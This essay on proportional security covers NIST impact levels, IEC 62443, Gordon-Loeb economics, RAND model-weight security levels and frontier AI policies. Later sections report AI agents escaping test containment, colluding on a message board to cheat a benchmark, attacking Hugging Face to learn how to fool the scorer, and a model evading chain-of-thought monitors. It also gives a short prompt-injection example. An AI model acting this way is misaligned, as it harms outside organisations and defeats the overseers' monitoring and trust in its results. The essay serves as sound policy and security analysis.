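The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades systems by the harm a breach could do. Under its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), which is still in force, an agency gives each type of information in a system three ratings, one each for what would happen if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

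| Rating | Effect of a breach | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but without deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

The system then takes the highest rating for each property among all the information it holds. Public information may need no confidentiality, but a whole system always rates at least low, because it also contains internal data that an attacker could use. Here is how a film recommender and the hospital's triage tool might come out:

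| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender: viewing histories | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Recommender: film catalogue | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Recommender as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Triage tool: patient records and scores | Moderate | High | High |
| Triage tool: staff rotas | Low | Low | Low |
| Triage tool as a whole | Moderate | High | High |

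A bad film suggestion does little harm, but a person's viewing history can reveal their religion or sexuality. In a hospital triage tool, an altered score could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. The tool's availability rating is high because an outage on a busy night could have the same effect. A moderate rating might be enough for a hospital whose nurses regularly practise triage by hand.

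The second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), uses these ratings to set requirements. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall impact level, which determines the baseline, or minimum set of security measures, that the agency must start from. The recommender is therefore a moderate-impact system, and the triage tool is a high-impact one.

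Under this rule, the triage tool gets the high baseline even though its confidentiality rating is only moderate. NIST's reason is that a breach of one property usually affects the others. For example, a stolen password is a loss of confidentiality, but the thief can use it to change patients' scores. Agencies can tailor a baseline, within limits, to remove measures that don't suit the system.

Impact ratings have two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, "high" has no upper limit, so a tool that could kill one patient and a system that could kill thousands get the same rating. Second, NIST rates only the information in a system and assumes, for simplicity, that this also covers the worst its running programs could do. An agent that can order medicines but stores only a public price list would get a low confidentiality rating, and an assessor who looked only at the price list could easily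 set its integrity rating too low. Assessors should therefore rate what an AI system can do as well as the information it holds.

### Grading by attacker

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, grades protection by the attackers it should withstand. It has four security levels:

| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
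|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

Engineers divide a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and identify the connections between them, called conduits. They set a target security level for each zone and compare it with the level the installed equipment achieves. They can also set separate targets for seven kinds of requirement, so a zone might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality. This costs less than following NIST's highest-rating rule, but engineers then have to check for themselves whether a leak could lead to tampering.

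Although the standard wasn't written for either of the AI systems above, its principle applies to both. A film producer who uses fake accounts to push a film up the recommendations is roughly a level 2 attacker. A criminal gang that specialises in hospitals is closer to level 3. RAND's security levels for model weights also rank attackers by ability.

Unlike safety integrity levels, these levels have no associated failure rates. Engineers design a level 3 zone to resist a certain kind of attacker, but nobody has measured how often such attackers get in.

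The definitions also become less stable as attackers' abilities change. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that AI can help unsophisticated attackers, and that AI agents can increasingly operate network scanners and password crackers by themselves. An amateur with such an agent has the skills and motivation of a level 2 attacker but some of the means of level 3, so a zone built for level 2 could become too weak.

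The four levels also don't separately grade what an attacker knows about a model and its defences. A draft that NIST (2026) released in November classifies attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft doesn't set levels, but a committee could use its taxonomy to define some.

### Grading by priority

A security team also has to decide what to do first. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, such as understanding its legal obligations. The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues ranks these outcomes for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate, and 3 is "foundational", meaning less urgent but still necessary.

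| Outcome | Securing AI | Defending with AI | Withstanding AI attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the organisation's mission | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Understand legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Explain which services outsiders depend on | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| State how much risk is acceptable | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The profile ranks tasks, not systems, so the film recommender and the triage tool start with the same priorities. It can't match security to harm unless someone has already rated the harm. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it. A hospital securing a triage tool would be wise to do so, since it can hardly treat its legal duties towards patients as less urgent.

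NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

NIST's planned "control overlays" for AI would connect more directly to the impact levels. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a fully specified set of security measures made by tailoring a baseline. The triage tool could start from the high baseline and the recommender from the moderate one, and both could then use the overlay for predictive AI. The impact level would determine how strict the general measures were, and the overlay would add protection for assets such as training data and model weights.

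NIST is planning five overlays, which cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. More than a year later, the newest item on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was still an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October.

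### Grading by economics

None of these methods determines how much money to spend. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a way to calculate it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm chooses its spending *z* to maximise:

(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

Here *v* is the probability of a breach without the spending, *S* is the probability after it, and *L* is the loss from a breach. The first part is the expected loss the firm avoids, and the second is the cost of avoiding it. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

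Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of *S*, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. The simplest case shows where this number comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. The best spending is then:

*z* = ln(*avL*) ÷ *a*

With *k* = *avL*, the firm's optimal spending is a share ln(*k*) ÷ *k* of the expected loss. This share peaks at 1/*e*, when *k* = *e*. If *k* is 1 or less, the first dollar spent saves no more than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

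If a firm has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, its expected loss is $2 million, so it should spend at most about $740,000 on security. If the same breach would cost society as a whole $1 billion, the expected loss is $200 million and the limit is about $74 million.

The ceiling is often far above the best amount. Suppose the available measures are effective enough that the firm's best spending just reaches its ceiling, which means that every $510,000 halves the probability of a breach:

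| | Counting only the firm's loss | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on spending | $0.74 million | $74 million |
| Best spending | $0.74 million | $4.1 million |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Society's remaining expected loss | $74 million | $0.74 million |

An extra $3.4 million of spending would therefore save society about $73 million. The firm won't spend it voluntarily, because $4.1 million is twice what it would expect to lose with no protection. This is the main economic reason for regulators to set a minimum level of security. They could instead make the firm pay for all the harm it causes, but a firm with $50 million in assets can't pay $1 billion in damages, so the threat would not make it careful enough.

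The 37% rule has known exceptions. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets the model's original conditions but where the optimal spending is up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, the share can approach 100%. For example, suppose the firm's 20% risk comes in equal parts from 18 separate weaknesses that cost $100,000 each to fix. Each fix saves about $111,000 in expected losses, so the firm should make all 18. That costs $1.8 million, or 90% of the expected loss.

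Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the rule holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the last fix removes all the remaining risk. Real cases probably often don't meet it either, because attackers who find one way in blocked can try another, and most of the benefit may come only when the firm closes the last one. The 37% figure is a useful check on a budget, but a firm shouldn't reject a worthwhile measure because of it.

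The model also treats the loss *L* as fixed, although reducing it is sometimes the cheapest option. For example, removing an agent's permission to make large payments costs almost nothing and reduces the loss from prompt injection, while spending more on filters may barely change the probability of a breach.

### Where proportionality strains

The economic method needs a probability of attack, and past frequencies are a poor guide to it. Even if attackers' methods stay the same, a firm with a 20% chance of a breach each year has about an 11% chance of going ten years without one, so a decade without a breach can't rule out a 20% risk. If the firm knows only that its risk is between 1% and 20%, its spending ceiling could be anywhere from $37,000 to $740,000. Records of past attacks are also incomplete. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders understand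 them better.

Insurers price the risk of common attacks using thousands of past claims. Their figures are reasonable for an ordinary firm facing ordinary criminals, but they can't support an estimate for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. Impact ratings avoid this problem because they don't use probabilities, so they are a better starting point when the possible harm is severe. However, an organisation that relies on them may spend a lot protecting a system that nobody wants to attack.

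General-purpose models pose a different problem because their developers can't know in advance what people will use them for. The same language model might recommend films for one customer and help a hospital with triage. If the developer secures the model for the most dangerous use anyone could find, every customer pays for that protection, but if the developer assumes harmless uses, the hospital gets too little.

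The job of rating potential harm is best divided between the organization that uses an AI system and the developer of the underlying model. A hospital, for example, knows what its own tool does, so it can rate the harm that would result if someone altered the tool's scores. The developer should protect the model weights according to the most harmful thing the model can do, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards and use the model for any purpose. The developer can do this only if it knows what the model can do.

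Proportional security can also fail when systems are connected. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaking into the hospital's triage tool directly, and a 30% chance of breaking into the menu planner, which has weak protection because it got a low grade. If the two systems share a network and one in five menu planner break-ins lets the attacker move across to the triage tool, the attacker has a 6% chance of reaching it indirectly, six times the chance of a direct break-in. Extra protection for the triage tool's own login page would not reduce this indirect risk.

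Attackers used a route of this kind against the American retailer Target in 2013. They stole a refrigeration contractor's login details, worked their way to the payment system and took the details of about 40 million cards. Nobody would have graded the contractor's account as highly as the card data.

Organisations can separate their systems, as IEC 62443 does with its zones and conduits, or grade each system by everything an attacker could reach from it. AI agents make separation harder because they are useful partly for connecting systems. If a hospital gives one assistant access to both its menu planner and its triage tool, instructions hidden in a recipe could cause the assistant to change a patient's triage score. The assistant should therefore have at least the grade of the most critical system it can alter, and so should any source of text that it can't reliably treat as data rather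 than instructions.

### A common baseline with graded additions

These difficulties are a good reason to give every system the same basic protection and add more where the potential harm is greater. The basics would include timely software updates, strong logins, limited permissions and activity logs. They are relatively cheap because one team can provide them for all the systems, and they still offer some protection if somebody has underestimated the harm a system could cause.

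The basics also protect more than the system they are installed on. Suppose they cost $10,000 a year for each of the hospital's ten systems. Based only on the menu planner's own possible loss of $20,000, the 37% rule would justify spending at most $7,400 on it, even if an attack were certain. But securing the menu planner also helps close the indirect route to the triage tool, which is worth far more. The basics cost $100,000 in total, leaving $900,000 for the triage tool and the connections around it.

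Federal agencies already use a version of this design. Even a low-impact system must meet the low baseline, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) adds a privacy baseline for systems at every impact level. In Europe, ETSI's baseline combined with the risk analysis in prEN 18282 would work similarly.

One objection to minimum security requirements is that organisations tend to treat them as all they need to do. Another is that organisations usually grade the potential harm of their own systems and have a financial reason to choose a low grade. A regulator can reduce both problems by checking the grades of a sample of systems, starting with those that could do the most harm or that connect to such systems. NIST requires agencies to grade their systems across the whole organisation, with senior officials involved. This is sensible because the team that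 runs a menu planner may not know that the planner shares a network with a triage tool.

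## Security levels for the most capable AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models must protect the model weights from theft. They must also protect outside systems from the model, because an agent that is good at hacking can break into other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it.

Isolating the computers that run a model helps secure its weights and prevent it from causing harm, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. An agent with an internet connection can do a lot of damage even if its weights never leave those computers.

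### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scheme from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, such as hacking into servers, bribing staff and tampering with hardware before delivery. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level for each class.

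| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as software updates and strong logins |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough use of standard industry practice |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and outside experts who try to break in |
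| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Stricter isolation, and tighter control of staff and suppliers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks and purpose-built secure hardware |

Like the levels in IEC 62443, these security levels describe the attackers a system should withstand rather than a measured chance of theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5, the top level, only as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

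Model weights are large files, which gives defenders an advantage. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it out of the building in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. An outgoing link at the slower speed could still carry 200 text answers a second at 5 kilobytes each. Limiting the link's speed therefore gives security staff time to notice a theft, although a large commercial service would need much more capacity.

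This defence doesn't work for the know-how behind a model, so a developer could keep its weights safe and still lose what a rival needs to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a training technique. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and defines five more security levels for protecting it.

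### What the higher levels cost

Any large developer seems able to reach Level 3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security measures, adapted from the NIST catalogue that US agencies use, and estimates that a company could implement them in six to 12 months. The measures address the 31 attack routes that RAND considers most feasible for criminals and insiders.

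The best-known American developers may not have got that far. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own admission is better evidence. The company said in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

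Level 5 is much further away. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in May 2026 is a first revision. The task force behind it has more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the group hopes that leading developers will be protected against attacks by states by 2028.

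Developers could reach security level 5 sooner if they only needed to run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that engineers could build today. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects some of them with data diodes (hardware that lets data flow in only one direction), and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components. The facility is inflexible, however, because it has limited connections, fixed software and few people on site. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training a new model under such restrictions would be harder, since researchers change their software constantly.

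The financial cost is still uncertain. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the AI think tank IAPS, calls for a small pilot to test the cost and feasibility of advanced security. Waiting could also be expensive. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, told TIME's *Exclusive Report* in 2025 that companies might be unable to upgrade dozens of data centres to the required level. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure buildings and supply chains take years to develop, while models improve in months.

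Slower research may be a bigger burden on developers than the expense of secure buildings. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, former White House official Brianna Rosen says stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow model development. A company that took these measures alone would risk falling behind its rivals.

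### Thresholds for stronger protection

Guarding every model against a billion-dollar attack would be wasteful. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they promise stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, whose common elements include these thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards for released models.

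OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. The company won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also sufficiently reduce this risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each threshold. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, recommended level 2 for models that could significantly assist serious cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. Anthropic wrote its own security standard, ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attacks. In February 2026, it rewrote the broader policy around regular risk reports like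 the one from August.

Google DeepMind's approach makes it easier for outsiders to see which attackers a model should be safe from, but recommending a security level doesn't show that the company has reached it. Outsiders can learn more about actual shortcomings from Anthropic's reports, though Anthropic decides what to include. Level 2 seems low for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, because states would want to steal such a model and level 2 isn't designed to stop even organised criminals.

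### GPT-6 Astra, from evaluation to safeguard

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

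OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, and it scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. These are strong results because the expert assessments used real software and Astra succeeded at the task that the threshold describes.

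The rule for development takes effect too late to protect some of the development it is meant to cover, because evaluators can detect a dangerous capability only after training has produced it. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's training and its largest planned training run while it strengthened security, and restarted that run on 28 August. A developer that wants safeguards in place from the beginning needs an earlier trigger, such as a forecast or a lower score on the same tests.

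The safeguards address both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model:

| Risk | Main safeguards | OpenAI's test result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Astra for attacks | Training to refuse, automatic checks on requests and answers, limited access | Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get round its training, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra acts without permission | Training to stay within scope, and monitors that can stop a task | Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in a simulated test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs |

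A persistent attacker can keep trying until a request falls in the 8.5% that the model doesn't refuse, so OpenAI also needs the automatic checks, which the refusal figure doesn't cover. The zero in the other test is encouraging, but OpenAI based the simulation on an incident it already knew about, so the result might not hold in other kinds of situations.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to extend this access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses such requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

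For its internal systems, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the weights, and monitoring of everything the model does. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI says Astra is generally less likely to break its rules, but chain-of-thought monitoring has become less dependable as the possible harm has grown. Later that month, the company shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

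### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards inside isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the containment controls, reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

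METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

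The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. Many joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, but the attack didn't improve their scores.

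OpenAI identified four patterns behind this: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the surrounding systems for ways to cheat, and the training then reinforced this behaviour.

The company also missed several chances to intervene:

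| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the message board and unapproved internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
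| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert came nearly ten weeks after the first message and eight days after the break-in. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board, even though colleagues had noticed it in May.

OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights, delayed major training runs, isolated its test systems more strictly and restricted their internet access. It also increased monitoring of agents' reasoning and, according to OpenAI's technical report, centralised its response to incidents. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, because METR and Redwood agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards or the planned changes.

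Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It later halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

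### Security duties in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet this duty.

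Under the code, each developer sets its own security goal instead of following numbered security levels. The goal names the attackers the developer intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others it expects, possibly including state hackers. The developer then chooses measures to meet the goal, such as limiting access to the weights, vetting staff and having outsiders test its defences.

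Developers that sign the code must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days of learning about it. A company with poor monitoring may discover a breach later, which pushes back its deadline. In the Hugging Face case, a five-day limit starting on 19 July would have ended on 24 July, 13 days after the break-in.

The European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and it requested information from developers that month. Such requests can reveal a company's security goal, but the Commission still has to decide whether that goal is adequate. Compliance on paper may not reduce risks enough: METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy based mainly on the code could look like, but METR says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

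### Whether established practice would have been enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that the breaches of 2026 resulted from ordinary carelessness. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) says companies "could and should have" prevented them with longstanding security practices, and that developers failed to detect most of the incidents until long afterwards because their monitoring was inadequate. The earlier *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) says stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack. It calls for new laws to focus on risks that real incidents have demonstrated.

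OpenAI's chronology largely supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping their test environments. A security team can investigate unexplained internet traffic from a supposedly offline system without a new theory of AI.

Security failures alone don't explain why the agents attacked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better isolation would have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have removed the tendency that training had reinforced. The agents also used flaws that nobody knew about, so installing software updates promptly couldn't have stopped them. Good security practice allows for unknown flaws by adding further barriers, but a barrier that lasts for weeks against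 a few human attackers may not last as long against hundreds of agents that share every discovery.

The EFF's argument is convincing for the 2026 incidents, but it barely addresses theft by states. Standard industry practice corresponds roughly to level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that even level 3 is too low for current models, including those that companies use only internally, because the models may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, anyone who stole one would gain skills that once required a large team. AI also makes attacks cheaper, so RAND's levels, like those in IEC 62443, may come to offer less protection than their definitions suggest.

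The two positions are closer than they sound. RAND built its level 3 from existing NIST measures, so a company that followed established practice thoroughly would already have done much of the work needed to reach that level. The higher levels add protection against attackers that most businesses never have to consider. It makes sense to require level 3 soon, since RAND thinks companies can reach it within a year. It also makes sense to start building for level 5 before anyone is certain it is necessary, because construction takes a long time.

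### Who should set the thresholds

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, decided that Astra had met it and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. There were good reasons to revise the framework after the attack, but a company that sets its own threshold can relax it to allow a release worth billions.

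*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have US federal agencies publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, and developers that hid known risks would face penalties.

Precedents in other dangerous industries lend some support to outside rules. RAND reviewed security regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that overseers created them because they believed the market wasn't producing adequate safeguards. As in the Gordon and Loeb example, most of the harm from a breach at an AI developer would fall on others. OpenAI itself now wants governments to require developers to secure their systems (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

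In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The White House decided not to publish the framework for assessing the models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some tests must stay secret, but wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review. Export controls use public thresholds of this kind, such as limits on processor speed. Semafor's *View* is more sympathetic to the White House, arguing that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe and that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does.

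That is a good argument for letting developers design and run many of the tests, but not for letting them set the threshold for passing. A public body could set the threshold and the minimum security that goes with it, while independent examiners check the results. The body would need to revise the threshold regularly, as companies do theirs, but it would not have the conflict of interest that comes with having a product to launch.

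### The cost to open-weight release

None of the five levels can protect weights that a developer has published. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A law that required level 3 for every model above some threshold would effectively ban open release of those models.

Such a ban would have drawbacks. Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier, and let researchers examine a model directly. They also keep prices down. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, charged $0.87 per million tokens of output for its V4-Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. The models aren't equally capable, but many users don't need the best one.

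Restrictions may also help only temporarily. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of those behind the Hugging Face attack. IAPS estimates that China's AI developers are seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If an equally capable open model appears after eight months, a secure data centre will have protected the original for only that long.

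Eight months can still be valuable if defenders use them. R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser using Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

Under the EU's code, a developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing an inferior model. But it also means that when one company publishes a powerful model, it can release many others from the commitment for their less capable models.

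Open release is reasonable for models that add little to what attackers can already download, and this covers most models. Before openly releasing a model that adds more, the developer should test it with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them, and should give defenders time to prepare. A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
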